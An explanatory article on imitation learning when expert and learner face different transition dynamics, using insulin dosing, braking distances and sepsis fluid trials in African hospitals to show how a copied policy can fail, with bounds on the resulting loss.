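# Copying an expert's policy under different transition dynamics in healthcare and autonomous driving

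## What does a learner copy from an expert, and what are transition dynamics?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system, the learner, acquires a skill from records of someone who already has it. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, a survey by Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), calls the source of the records the expert, which may be a person or another program. The records are called demonstrations. They are sequences of the situations the expert met, usually together with what the expert did. For example, a hospital may hold years of charts in which nurses adjusted insulin drips, and a car maker may hold thousands of hours of recorded human driving.

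The expert made those records in a particular environment, with certain patients or in a certain car. That environment is the expert's setting, and the environment where the trained system must act is the learner's setting. *State-only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Gangwani and Peng, 2020) points out that most methods assume the two settings are the same. In practice they often differ, so an action that worked well for the expert can have a different effect when the learner repeats it.

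### States, actions and their effects

When a patient in intensive care has high blood glucose, a nurse sets the rate of an insulin infusion, measures the glucose again later, and adjusts the rate. Frost and Harris (2026), in *Insulin4RL*, extracted 376,310 such decisions, made for 12,209 patients, from a hospital database. The state is the information on which a decision can depend. In their dataset, it consists of up to 400 recent events, drawn from 140 kinds of measurement, drug and personal detail. The action is to leave the infusion alone, stop it, or change its rate by some number of units per hour.

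The second example is a car approaching an obstacle. Its state includes its speed and its distance from the obstacle, and the action is the pressure on the brake. A moment later, the car has a new speed and distance. Real driving systems work with far more than this. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists camera images, laser scans, maps and route commands among the inputs, and steering, throttle or a whole planned path among the outputs.

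A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of actions, for each state. A hospital's dosing protocol is a policy, and so is a driver's habit of braking early. The transition dynamics, usually written T(s'|s,a), are the probabilities of each next state s', given the present state s and the action a. For insulin, T describes how much a given infusion lowers the glucose of a patient in a given condition. For braking, T depends on the tyres, the brakes, the weight of the car and the road surface, and on how other drivers react if the state includes them.

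The expert chooses the policy but not the transition dynamics, T, which researchers can estimate from records. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* fitted a "patient model" that predicts the next state from the present state and the insulin dose. It then trained a dosing policy partly on clinicians' doses and partly on the policy's simulated results in that model.

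Two more definitions complete the picture. A reward function gives a score to each state or action, and the return is the sum of these scores over time, with later ones discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, write the return of a policy π in terms of how often the policy visits each state. This state visit distribution, which papers call the state occupancy measure, is

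ρ(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π, T),

and the expected return is the sum of ρ(s)R(s) over all states, divided by 1 − γ. The policy and the dynamics both enter through ρ. If T changes while π and R stay fixed, the same policy visits different states and can earn a different return.

### Why hospitals and roads rely on recordings

A system can also find a policy through reinforcement learning, by trying actions and keeping those that earn rewards, but this experimentation is a problem in hospitals. In *Imitation learning for clinical decision support in pediatric ECMO*, Golivand Darvishvand, Skinner and colleagues (2026) studied children on a machine that supports a failing heart or lungs, and they call such experimentation "ethically and practically impossible" in that ward. Frost and Harris likewise attribute the scarcity of prospective trials to ethical and practical barriers. Driving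 poses a similar problem, because a car learning to brake by trial and error on public roads would sometimes fail to stop.

The reward is also hard to write down. The ECMO records contain no score for each decision, only the patient's eventual outcome. For insulin, Frost and Harris supply several candidates, including the next glucose reading and survival at five points between 1 and 28 days. Their own experiments used a glucose risk formula that makes the reward highest near 112 mg/dL and negative below about 77 or above about 165. *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management* also penalises readings outside a target range, with larger penalties at the extremes. Someone has to choose the range and the size of the penalties, and an algorithm will optimise for whatever they chose. A driving reward has to combine more terms, since a good drive makes progress, avoids collisions, obeys the rules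 and is comfortable, and there is no agreed way to weigh a harsh stop against a late arrival. Demonstrations let designers avoid setting these weights by hand, because the expert has already made the trade-offs.

### Actions, goals or visited states

Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning to fit a policy that predicts the expert's action from each recorded state. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, gives the usual measures of error. When the action is a quantity, such as a steering angle, the error is the squared difference between the policy's action and the expert's. When the choice is among a few options, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action. Neither measure uses the next state, so a clone can match the expert closely without any information about what the actions do. Frost and Harris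 trained a clone of the clinicians in their data, and its doses differed from the recorded ones by 0.611 units per hour on average in patients held back from training. That figure measures agreement with clinicians, not how the clone's doses would have affected patients' glucose.

Action labels can also depend on the transition dynamics. The ECMO records did not include what clinicians did, so Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues inferred it from changes in the data. Three of their four actions are defined by measurements of the patient. For example, a rise in arterial oxygen pressure of more than 25 mmHg within an hour counts as a decision to increase it. A clone trained on these labels copies a mixture of the clinician's choice and the patient's response, and the same adjustment could be labelled differently in a child who responded less.

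Inverse reinforcement learning aims to recover the expert's goal by searching for a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour, and then computes a policy that does well by that reward. In the version that Viano and colleagues study, the learner looks for policies whose state visit distribution matches the expert's and chooses the one with the most random actions, so as to assume nothing beyond the match. They define the reward on states only, because the worth of an action depends on the dynamics. For insulin, the hope is that the learner can infer "keep glucose within this range" from the charts and work out its own doses. The inference still starts from states that the expert reached under the expert's dynamics, which is a weakness when the learner cannot reach them.

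Adversarial imitation compares the states that the learner and the expert visit and, in its original form, the actions they take there. In Ho and Ermon's *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), a classifier is trained to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's, and the learner's policy earns a reward whenever the classifier mistakes its pairs for the expert's. Training alternates between the classifier and the policy until the classifier can no longer separate the pairs well. By then, the learner visits each state and takes each action there about as often as the expert did. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) cautions that the reward learned this way might not correspond to a true reward. The method also needs new data from the learner's own policy, which in medicine means using a simulator or real patients. Later variants drop the actions and compare only states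 or pairs of successive states. According to the survey *Learning from Observation* (2025), matching pairs of successive states assumes that the learner can bring about the same changes of state as the expert. A change of state is a feasible transition if the learner can produce it with one of its own actions.

### Dynamics mismatch and three problems that resemble it

The expert and the learner have a dynamics mismatch when the probability of reaching a next state, T(s'|s,a), differs between them for at least some states s and actions a. Viano and colleagues isolate the problem by giving both settings the same states, actions, starting conditions and reward, so that only T differs. Their example is a car that learns from demonstrations made in a car with different technical characteristics. At the same speed and pedal pressure, for instance, a loaded van on a wet road needs more distance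 to stop than the empty car used in the demonstrations. Similarly, the same insulin infusion lowers glucose less in a patient whose body responds weakly to insulin. *Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity* (2022) adds the extreme case, in which some or all of the expert's transitions are infeasible for the learner. For example, no amount of pedal pressure will stop the van where the car stopped.

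**Compounding error** can occur even when the dynamics stay the same. As Santana explains it, a clone departs slightly from what the expert would have done and reaches a state the expert seldom visited. Because the training data contain few examples of that state, the clone's next action is worse and it departs further. A cloned driver, for example, drifts toward the edge of the lane, where a careful human has left few examples of how to get back. *PilotNet*, an early camera-to-steering system from NVIDIA, was trained on artificially shifted and rotated views for this reason, according to *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026). The same paper cites Ross and Bagnell's result that a clone's total error can grow with the square of the number of steps, and describes a remedy, DAgger, in which the expert labels the states the learner reached. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026), also about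 driving, tests how well a clone can perform when trained on fixed recordings without such labels. In healthcare, a clone gives slightly too little insulin and glucose rises to levels that nurses would have corrected hours earlier, so the charts contain few decisions to copy.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that when actions are quantities such as steering angles, a smooth, deterministic learner can make much larger errors in use than on the expert's data. The gap can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even under the expert's own dynamics and when those dynamics damp out disturbances. The result holds for any method that learns from expert data alone, but more complex policies, such as those that commit to several actions at a time, can avoid this growth in error. Plain cloning can also avoid it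 if the demonstrations are spread widely enough.

Compounding error and dynamics mismatch are separate problems. If the learner copied the expert's policy perfectly in every state, there would be no first error to compound, but the van would still hit the obstacle because its dynamics differ from the expert's.

**Observation change** alters the readings but not the body or the car. Frost and Harris's formal model uses one function for how the patient's true condition develops and another for the noisy, irregular measurements that reach the chart. If a hospital adopts a glucose meter that reads higher than the old one on the same blood, a clone will give too much insulin, although insulin works as before. For driving, *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors* (Hashimoto, Goto and colleagues, 2026) compared planners on images rendered as if the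 car's cameras had moved. When the cameras were one metre higher, the average distance between the path planned by a system called DiffusionDrive and the recorded human path rose from 0.57 m to 1.46 m, and the system's collision rate rose from 0.08% to 0.81%.

Their own planner failed badly when the cameras moved one metre along the car, with an error of 6.61 m. The error fell to 0.51 m when they used the old camera settings in its position calculation, so the fault lay in the inputs. The tests measured distance from a recorded path without driving a car. That distance is a weak guide to safety, because AD-MLP, a planner that uses no camera images, had the lowest distance in every condition.

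**Goal change** alters the reward. Frost and Harris note that the ideal approach to glucose control is unclear for different groups of patients, so two intensive care units can reasonably disagree about how to treat the same reading. A policy cloned from the stricter unit would overtreat patients by the other unit's standards, even if every dose had its expected effect. In driving, Guan and colleagues observe that the same view calls for different actions depending on whether the route goes left, right or straight on. Conditional imitation learning handles this by giving the policy the route command as an extra input.

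These problems often occur together, and fixing one may not fix the others. *Policy Transfer across Visual and Dynamics Domain Gaps via Iterative Grounding* (2021) reports robot control experiments in which both the images and the dynamics differed between settings. The full method translated both images and actions, and performance dropped sharply when the researchers translated only the images.

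The boundary between these problems also depends on what the designers include in the state. A policy that receives only a glucose reading can't distinguish between two patients with the same reading, so if one of them responds weakly to insulin, the difference counts as a dynamics mismatch. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* describes a system whose state includes the change in glucose per unit of insulin over the preceding hours. That ratio puts the two patients in different states, so a single T can cover both if the training records contain enough patients like the second one.

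## Why can a good policy fail under different dynamics, and how much can be lost?

When the expert and the learner share the same dynamics, more demonstrations bring a clone closer to the expert. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves this for an expert who always takes the same action in the same state. Its upper limit on the clone's expected shortfall in reward is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations. The proof assumes that the learner chooses from a finite set of policies that includes the expert's. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with the number of steps when the total reward was held fixed. The growth with the square of the number of steps described in the previous section is therefore not inevitable.

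These guarantees apply only in the environment where the expert made the demonstrations. If the dynamics differ, a clone can do arbitrarily badly even with infinite data, as Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) point out in *Learning When to Stop*. This is partly because new dynamics can lead to states the expert never encountered, and demonstrations from the old setting don't show what the expert would have done there. But a clone can fail even if it would choose the expert's action in every state, because that action may be wrong under the new dynamics.

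### The best action depends on its effects

The worth of an action a in a state s is

Q(s,a) = R(s) + γ Σ T(s'|s,a) V(s'),

where the sum runs over all next states s', and V(s') is the return that the policy can expect from s' onwards. The best action is the one with the highest Q. Because T is part of the formula, a change in T can change which action comes out on top, even if the reward stays the same. Demonstrations show which action was best under the expert's dynamics, and a million more of them would show the same action.

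Gangwani and Peng trained an expert policy for the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, under normal gravity, then ran the same policy at half gravity. Its return fell so far that they judged direct transfer infeasible. Imitation error could not have caused the drop, because the robot was using the expert's own policy. Chae, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics*, likewise warn that a policy learned by imitation in a single environment can fail catastrophically when the dynamics change.

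Some methods go beyond cloning and use the transitions in the demonstrations to estimate how often the expert visits each state. These methods also fail when the dynamics shift, according to *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning* (2025).

The usual measures of success can also fail to reveal the problem. Goel and colleagues compare the learner with the same expert acting in the new environment, without assuming that the expert performs well there. Suppose a driver who has only known dry roads brakes too late on ice. A clone that brakes at the same moment has no regret by this measure, though both cars hit the obstacle. Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar (2026), in *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins*, train a learner to keep its disagreement with the expert's actions small under the worst dynamics within a chosen range. This prepares the learner for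 states that the expert would visit if the dynamics changed, and improved results on simulated robots. But a perfect copy of the expert has zero disagreement under any dynamics, including those in which the expert's actions are harmful.

### An insulin dose and a braking distance

The following example is simplified arithmetic and not dosing advice. It ignores meals, delays and everything else that affects glucose.

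The expert treats a patient whose glucose falls by 40 mg/dL for each unit of insulin. The reading is 200 and the target is 120, so the expert gives 2 units and the patient reaches the target. The learner gives the same dose to a patient who also has a reading of 200, but whose glucose falls by 80 mg/dL per unit. Two units bring this patient down to 40, which is dangerously low, while 1 unit would have reached the target.

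The expert's goal of a glucose level of 120 was right for both patients, but the action that achieved it was right for only one of them.

The braking example is similar. A car that brakes as hard as the road allows stops in a distance of v²/(2μg), where v is its speed, μ is the friction between tyres and road, and g is 9.81 m/s². At 20 m/s (72 km/h), this is about 25 m on a dry road with friction 0.8 and about 102 m on a slippery road with friction 0.2. The expert starts braking 35 m from an obstacle on the dry road and stops with more than 9 m to spare.

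A learner that does the same on the slippery road reaches the obstacle at about 16 m/s, or 58 km/h. To stop in time, it would have had to begin braking at least 102 m away or approach at no more than about 11.7 m/s. Both drivers want to stop before the obstacle and brake as hard as the road permits, so the learner's mistake is copying when the expert begins to brake.

### What feedback can correct

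A policy that chooses each action based on the current state can sometimes make up for an earlier wrong action. Suppose the expert's rule is to give one unit of insulin for every 40 mg/dL above 120. If the learner's patient responds half as strongly as the expert's, falling 20 mg/dL per unit, the first dose of 2 units brings the reading from 200 to 160 instead of 120. The rule then gives 1 unit, which brings it to 140, and another half unit, which brings it to 130. The patient spends longer above the target than necessary, but the same rule keeps bringing the reading closer to it, even if no one knows that the dynamics differ.

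The rule can't correct low blood sugar in a patient who responds twice as strongly to insulin. At a reading of 40, it gives no more insulin, but it can't remove the insulin already given. The patient would need a different treatment, such as sugar, which an insulin policy may not be able to give.

A driver can correct for weaker braking than expected if they notice it early enough and have braking power in reserve. For example, a car at 20 m/s that begins to brake gently 60 m from an obstacle must slow by about 3.3 m/s per second to stop in time. If a loaded van in the same position slows by only 2.5 m/s in the first second, it has 41 m left and must then slow by about 3.7 m/s per second. A dry road allows more than twice that, so the driver can still stop in time by pressing the pedal harder.

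The car on the slippery road cannot brake any harder. After one second of full braking it is still travelling at 18 m/s, which shows that the road is slippery, but by then it needs 83 m to stop and has only 16 m left. The opposite mistake does much less harm. A driver used to slippery roads who brakes fully 110 m from the obstacle on a dry road stops about 85 m short of it and can drive on, having lost some time and perhaps alarmed the driver behind.

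Feedback can correct an effect that is too weak by adding more of the same action, if enough time and capacity remain, but it can't undo an effect that was too strong or came too late.

A policy that can push in both directions can still fail if its actions have too strong an effect. For example, suppose a steering rule returns the expert's car to the lane centre in one correction. If the steering in another car is twice as strong, a car 1 m to the left of centre ends up 1 m to the right, then 1 m to the left again, and keeps alternating. If it is two and a half times as strong, the error grows to 1.5 m and then 2.25 m, and the car leaves the lane.

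In *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) studied a general version of this problem, in which the next state is a linear function of the present state and action, plus noise, and the cost grows with the squares of the state and action. They analyzed how much worse the best controller for slightly wrong dynamics does on the true system, which is equivalent to copying an expert who is optimal in a slightly different setting. The extra cost grows with the square of the error in the dynamics, so halving the error cuts the extra cost to a quarter.

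Under the insulin rule, a patient who responds 10% more strongly than expected ends at 112, 8 below the target, and one who responds 20% more strongly ends at 104, 16 below. If the loss is the squared distance from the target, doubling the error quadruples the loss, from 64 to 256.

This result holds only when the error is small enough. Mania and colleagues compare their controller with another group's, which is designed to allow for errors in the dynamics. That cautious controller has a guarantee that covers larger errors, but its performance loss grows in proportion to the error, so it does worse than theirs when the error is small. If the error is too large, a controller that doesn't allow for it may fail to stabilise the system.

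The result also depends on costs rising smoothly, whereas a collision raises them abruptly. The expert who brakes 35 m from the obstacle can still stop in time if the friction drops from 0.8 to about 0.58, but at a friction of 0.5 the car hits the obstacle at 7.5 m/s (27 km/h). The safety margin in the demonstrations determines how much mismatch a copied policy can tolerate, and the cloning objective does not reward learning how large that margin is.

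### When copying is safe

Copying is safe if the best action is the same in both settings, which can be true even when the dynamics differ a good deal. For example, when glucose is already low, giving no insulin is right whether a patient responds to insulin strongly or weakly. Choices among a few broad options are also more likely to carry over than exact quantities, since "reduce the infusion" can be right for two patients who need different reductions.

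In a simple example from Viano and colleagues, there are two actions to choose from at the starting state. The bad action always leads to a bad state. The good action always leads to a good state in the learner's setting, but in the expert's setting it sometimes leads to the bad one. The good action is best in both settings, so a learner that copies it loses nothing. Viano and colleagues use the example to show that a learner that matches the expert's states can do worse, because it must sometimes choose the bad action to visit the bad state as often as the expert did.

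Copying can also be safe when the best action differs, if errors are reversible and the learner observes them quickly. Foster and colleagues define a recoverability parameter, μ (not friction), that helps to make "reversible" precise. It is the largest loss that a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over again immediately, so a small μ means that the expert can recover from any one mistake with little loss.

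Foster and colleagues define this quantity for the expert's own environment, but a hospital or car maker would need its value in the learner's setting, with the best policy for that setting taking over after each mistake. The total loss is then at most that value times the expected number of wrong actions. The loss from stopping 85 m short of an obstacle is small, but the loss from braking at 35 m on the slippery road is very large, because no driver could avoid the collision after that.

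Quick observation matters because a slow effect looks like a weak one. Suppose each unit of insulin eventually lowers a patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL, as it did in the expert's patients, but only half of the fall appears before the next reading. After 2 units, the reading is 160, so the expert's rule gives another unit. Once all the insulin has taken effect, the patient's glucose is 80 instead of 120.

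For feedback to help, the policy must also have a sensible action for the state the mistake has left it in. A clone may lack one for the same reason that its errors compound, a limitation that *Physical AI* (2026) finds in every variant of cloning. The van in the earlier example was going at 17.5 m/s with 41 m left. If the expert always slowed down in good time, the records may contain nothing like that state, and the clone may not brake harder.

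### A limit on the loss

The loss from copying a policy has an upper bound that depends on how much the expert's dynamics, T_E, differ from the learner's, T_L. The ℓ1 distance, d, measures this difference. For each state and action, the absolute differences |T_E(s'|s,a) − T_L(s'|s,a)| are summed over all next states, and d is the largest of these sums. It is 0 if the dynamics are identical and can't exceed 2. If d = 0.1, at most 5% of the probability lies on different next states, as if one dose in twenty had an effect that the expert would not have expected.

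Let R, written without a state, be the largest absolute reward in any state. Returns then lie between −R/(1−γ) and R/(1−γ), so the returns of any two policies differ by at most 2R/(1−γ), which is 20 if R = 1 and γ = 0.9.

The next step is the simulation lemma, a standard result that limits how much the return of one fixed policy can change when the dynamics change. Let V_E(s) and V_L(s) be the policy's expected returns from state s in the two settings, and let T_E and T_L now be averages over the policy's actions. The reward in s itself cancels out, which leaves

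V_E(s) − V_L(s) = γ Σ [T_E(s'|s) − T_L(s'|s)] V_E(s') + γ Σ T_L(s'|s) [V_E(s') − V_L(s')].

The sum containing T_E − T_L is the effect of landing in different states at the next step. Since V_E is never larger than R/(1−γ) in absolute value, this part is at most γRd/(1−γ). The rest is the effect of different dynamics later on. If Δ is the largest difference in return from any state, that part is at most γΔ. Therefore Δ ≤ γRd/(1−γ) + γΔ, and solving for Δ gives

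Δ ≤ γRd/(1−γ)².

In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) prove that the limit is γd/(2(1−γ)²) for rewards between 0 and 1. Rewards between −R and R cover a range 2R times as wide, so the limit for them is 2R times as large. Agrawal and colleagues provide another way to reach the same limit. They prove that a change in dynamics moves at most γd/(2(1−γ)) of state visits to other states. With γ = 0.9 and d = 0.1, up to 45% of visits can move. If they all move from a state with reward 1 to a state with reward −1, the return falls by 9, the same limit that the simulation lemma gives.

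A copied policy needs the lemma twice, because the question is how it compares with the best policy for the learner's setting. Write J_E(π) and J_L(π) for the expected return of a policy π in the two settings. Let π_E be the expert's policy, optimal in the expert's setting, and let π_L be the best policy in the learner's. The loss from a perfect copy is

J_L(π_L) − J_L(π_E) = [J_L(π_L) − J_E(π_L)] + [J_E(π_L) − J_E(π_E)] + [J_E(π_E) − J_L(π_E)].

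The middle bracket can't be positive, because no policy beats the expert's in the expert's setting. Each of the outer brackets compares a single policy across the two settings, so the lemma limits each to γRd/(1−γ)². Together they give

loss ≤ 2γRd/(1−γ)².

If the expert is not quite optimal, we must add the expert's own shortfall to the limit. For learners that match states, Viano and colleagues prove a limit half as large, measured against the same learner without a mismatch.

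With γ = 0.9, R = 1 and d = 0.1, the loss from direct copying is at most 18. This bound rules out very little, because no two policies can differ in value by more than 20. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 1,980, although the largest possible loss is 200.

Lobel and Parr explain why the formula overshoots. It adds the same share of diverged probability at every step, so with d = 0.1 the total reaches 100% after 20 steps and 200% after 40. They instead track the share that still agrees, which is at least (1 − d/2)ᵗ after t steps, or about 36% after 20 steps. This gives a tighter limit on the change in one policy's return, and they construct a case that reaches it exactly. In that case, a small chance at each step of leaving a good state forever is enough to produce the largest possible change.

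A similar example shows how much direct copying can lose. Treatments A and B both earn a reward of 1 per step while the patient is in a good state, but each can carry a risk of permanent injury, after which the reward is −1 per step. Among the expert's patients, both risks are about 5% per step, but A's is slightly lower, so the expert always chooses A. Among the learner's patients, A's risk is 10% and B has none. The distance d is 0.1. With γ = 0.9, B earns a return of 10 and A about 0.5, so copying the expert loses about 9.5.

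The table gives the same calculations for other values, with R = 1. For d = 0.01, both risks are 0.5% among the expert's patients. Among the learner's patients, the first risk is 1% and the second is zero.

| γ | d | Largest possible loss | Standard limit | Limit from using Lobel and Parr's result twice | Loss in the two-treatment example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 20 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
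| 0.9 | 0.1 | 20 | 18 | 12.4 | 9.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 200 | 198 | 132 | 99.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 200 | 1,980 | 333 | 182 |

For small mismatches over short periods, the standard limit is close to the loss that can occur. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr for the view that finer analysis won't improve such limits much, and that progress has to come from what the learner is trained to do. For larger mismatches over long periods, both limits exceed the largest possible loss and so guarantee nothing. The actual loss can also be large in such cases, as in the bottom row, where the copied policy loses 182 out of a possible 200.

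### What the limit means for a hospital or a car maker

The formula allows the largest losses for decisions that depend on events many steps ahead. Its bound on the loss grows in proportion to the mismatch d, but roughly with the square of 1/(1−γ), which is about the number of steps that matter. That number is 10 with γ = 0.9 and 100 with γ = 0.99. For a hospital that adjusts insulin every hour, these are ten hours and about four days, and for a car that makes ten decisions a second, they are one second and ten seconds. Stopping from 20 m/s on the slippery road takes about ten seconds, so a driving policy needs γ of at least about 0.99. At that value, the bound is useful only when d is less than about 0.01, because otherwise it is no lower than the largest possible loss.

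In principle, the bound can also be used to show that copying is safe. If the expert's best action beats every alternative by more than 2γRd/(1−γ)² in every state, it remains the best action in the learner's setting. A hospital could also choose the largest loss it would tolerate and calculate how much mismatch that allows. To guarantee a loss of no more than 1 out of 20 with γ = 0.9, d must be below about 0.0056, which means that less than 0.3% of the probability shifts between next states for any state and action.

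Checking this from records would be very hard. If an action has two equally likely results, estimating their probabilities with a standard error of 0.28 percentage points takes about 32,000 observations of that action in the same state. All 376,310 insulin decisions that Frost and Harris collected would be enough for about twelve combinations of state and action. The hospital would also need data on actions that its clinicians rarely or never take.

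A large d, however, doesn't show that copying will do harm. It is the maximum over all states and actions, including those that neither policy ever reaches, and it can be just as large for harmless differences as for dangerous ones. If a dose always brings one patient to 120 mg/dL and another to 119, their next states never coincide and d is 2, its highest possible value. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), errors in a model of the dynamics matter only through their effect on the predicted value of the next state under the best policy. A difference of 1 mg/dL hardly changes that value, whereas a fall to 40 changes it a great deal. Asking which differences in response would change the right dose, or the latest safe moment to brake, is therefore more useful than estimating one overall distance.

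The limit also applies to an expected return, which averages over all possible outcomes. If one patient in a hundred responds twice as strongly to insulin as the rest, a policy copied from the others can have a small average loss and still lower that patient's glucose to 40 mg/dL.

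## What happens when a treatment policy is used on different patients or in another hospital?

A hospital that adopts a treatment policy from elsewhere keeps its own patients, staff and equipment. These are all part of the transition dynamics, T, which include everything that affects a patient between one decision and the next, apart from the action itself. For example, if a policy decides only how much fluid to give, the result also depends on whether a nurse notices that the patient's breathing is getting worse and whether the hospital has a ventilator.

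Much of the evidence concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which blood pressure can fall and organs can fail. Clinicians treat it with antibiotics, intravenous fluid (called a bolus when given quickly) and drugs that raise blood pressure (vasopressors).

### Where the differences come from

Patients can respond differently to the same treatment. *Effect of an Early Resuscitation Protocol on In-hospital Mortality Among Adults* (Andrews, Semler and colleagues, 2017) describes a test in Zambia of a sepsis protocol that allowed up to four litres of fluid in the first hours. Of the 106 patients in the protocol group, 41 received the full amount. Staff stopped the fluid early for 32 others because their breathing quickened or the oxygen in their blood fell.

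Patients' other illnesses also affect how their condition changes, whatever treatment they receive. Nearly 90% of the patients in that trial had HIV. *Clinical characteristics, management, and outcomes of sepsis in Lusaka, Zambia*, a study of 161 patients, found that those with HIV had about four times the odds of dying in hospital, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 to 17.

A treatment policy's effect also depends on the staffing and monitoring available to carry it out. *Effect of a tailored sepsis treatment protocol on patient outcomes* describes an emergency department in Ethiopia where a locally adapted protocol did not reduce deaths. Supplies were unreliable, and the department did not consistently train the new doctors who rotated through. An order to give fluid immediately has a different effect if the fluid arrives an hour later.

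What happens when a treatment goes wrong depends on the equipment available. In the Zambian trial, 208 of 209 patients were on general wards without mechanical ventilation. In trials of similar protocols in high-income countries, 30% to 70% of patients received mechanical ventilation.

Hospital records show only some of these differences, and they rarely include anything that stays constant within a hospital. For example, if every patient has a ventilator within reach, staff won't record that in the charts of patients who never need one, so a policy trained on the charts has no variable for ventilator availability.

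Datasets can omit information that matters. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) learned a treatment policy from data that lacked the source of each patient's infection, how soon clinicians dealt with that source, and laboratory cultures. Even recorded facts can be hard to interpret. In their study, 1% of patients in a Boston database were on ventilators when shock began, compared with 57% in a Pennsylvania hospital group. That gap could reflect differences in the patients, the hospitals' practices or how each database records ventilation.

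The mix of patients can also change in ways the records don't show. Suppose a treatment sends glucose out of range in 40% of patients with diabetes and 10% of other patients, and the records don't say who has diabetes. If 10% of a hospital's patients have it, the treatment appears to carry a 13% risk. In a hospital where 80% have it, the risk appears to be 34%. T therefore differs between the hospitals for any policy that doesn't receive the diagnosis, even though each patient would respond the same way in either one.

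### Two treatment protocols in African hospitals

Two randomised trials show what can happen when hospitals with few resources adopt treatment that is standard in richer ones. People, rather than a learning system, wrote and carried out both protocols, but the trials are relevant because they measured how a policy affected patients' survival.

The first was the Fluid Expansion As Supportive Therapy (FEAST) trial. Imperial College London's summary, *Mortality after Fluid Bolus in African Children with Severe Infection*, describes the practice the trial tested. Training programmes recommended giving up to 60 ml of fluid per kilogram of body weight within 15 minutes of diagnosing shock, and children who did not respond needed intensive care.

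*Mortality after fluid bolus in African children with severe infection* (2011) reports a trial in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda that randomly assigned 3,141 children with severe fever and poor circulation to a bolus of albumin solution, a bolus of saline, or no bolus. The boluses were 20 to 40 ml/kg, and all the children received slow maintenance fluids and antimicrobial drugs. By four hours, children in the bolus groups had received a median of 38 ml/kg of fluid in total, compared with 10 ml/kg in the no-bolus group, according to *Mortality risk over time after early fluid resuscitation in African children*.

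Within 48 hours, 111 of 1,050 children in the albumin group had died (10.6%), as had 110 of 1,047 in the saline group (10.5%) and 76 of 1,044 in the group without a bolus (7.3%). That is about 33 extra deaths for every 1,000 children who received a bolus. The trial's safety committee recommended stopping recruitment before it reached the planned 3,600 children. At four weeks, mortality was still higher in the albumin (12.2%) and saline (12.0%) groups than in the group without a bolus (8.7%).

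Andrews and colleagues ran the second trial at a 1,500-bed hospital in Zambia in 2012 and 2013. They randomly assigned 212 adults with sepsis and low blood pressure to a protocol or to usual care, and analysed 209 of them. Under the protocol, patients received two litres of fluid within an hour and up to two more over the next four hours. Staff checked breathing, blood oxygen and neck vein pressure after each litre, and stopped the fluid if any of these worsened past a set limit. Patients whose blood pressure stayed low then received dopamine, a vasopressor, and the protocol recommended a transfusion for severe anaemia. Under usual care, clinicians made these decisions themselves.

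The protocol group received a median of 3.5 litres of fluid in the first six hours, compared with 2.0 litres under usual care. Dopamine was given to 15 patients in the protocol group and 2 under usual care. In the protocol group, 51 of 106 patients died in hospital (48.1%), compared with 34 of 103 under usual care (33.0%), a difference of 15.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 28.3).

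In both trials, some early measurements improved more in the group with more deaths. Lactate, which builds up when tissues lack oxygen, fell by a median of 1.2 mmol/L under the Zambian protocol and 0.5 mmol/L under usual care. *Exploring mechanisms of excess mortality with early fluid resuscitation* (Maitland, George and colleagues, 2013), a later analysis of FEAST, reports that shock had resolved within an hour in 43% of children who received a bolus and 32% of those who did not. A reward based on these early signs would have led a learner to choose the deadlier policy in both trials.

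### Was patient response the cause?

Both trials show that the protocol increased deaths where the researchers tested it. Attributing those deaths to a dynamics mismatch also requires evidence that the same protocol helps, or at least does less harm, in the hospitals it came from. There is little such evidence for children's boluses. *WHO guidelines on fluid resuscitation in children* describes FEAST as the only randomised trial to compare a bolus with no bolus, and traces the earlier recommendation largely to expert opinion based on two case series at one centre. Boluses might therefore also harm children in well-equipped hospitals.

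The evidence for adults is mixed. Andrews and colleagues cite a trial of 263 adults at one US hospital in which early fluids, vasopressors and other measures reduced deaths, but three larger trials found no advantage over usual care. *Recognizing and managing sepsis* describes one of these, with 1,351 patients at 30 US sites. Mortality was 18% to 21% in all three groups, but patients in each averaged more than four litres of fluid in the first six hours, so the trial could not show whether giving that much fluid was better than giving little.

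Apart from any difference in dynamics, the Zambian protocol differed from the US original in its measurements and actions. The hospital had no central venous catheters, which measure pressure close to the heart, so staff judged the pressure from the neck veins. Breathing worsened in more than 30% of protocol patients, but fewer than 10% showed the rise in neck-vein pressure that was meant to warn of too much fluid. Dopamine was the only vasopressor available, and other studies had found better results with norepinephrine. Andrews and colleagues think the extra dopamine may have contributed to the deaths.

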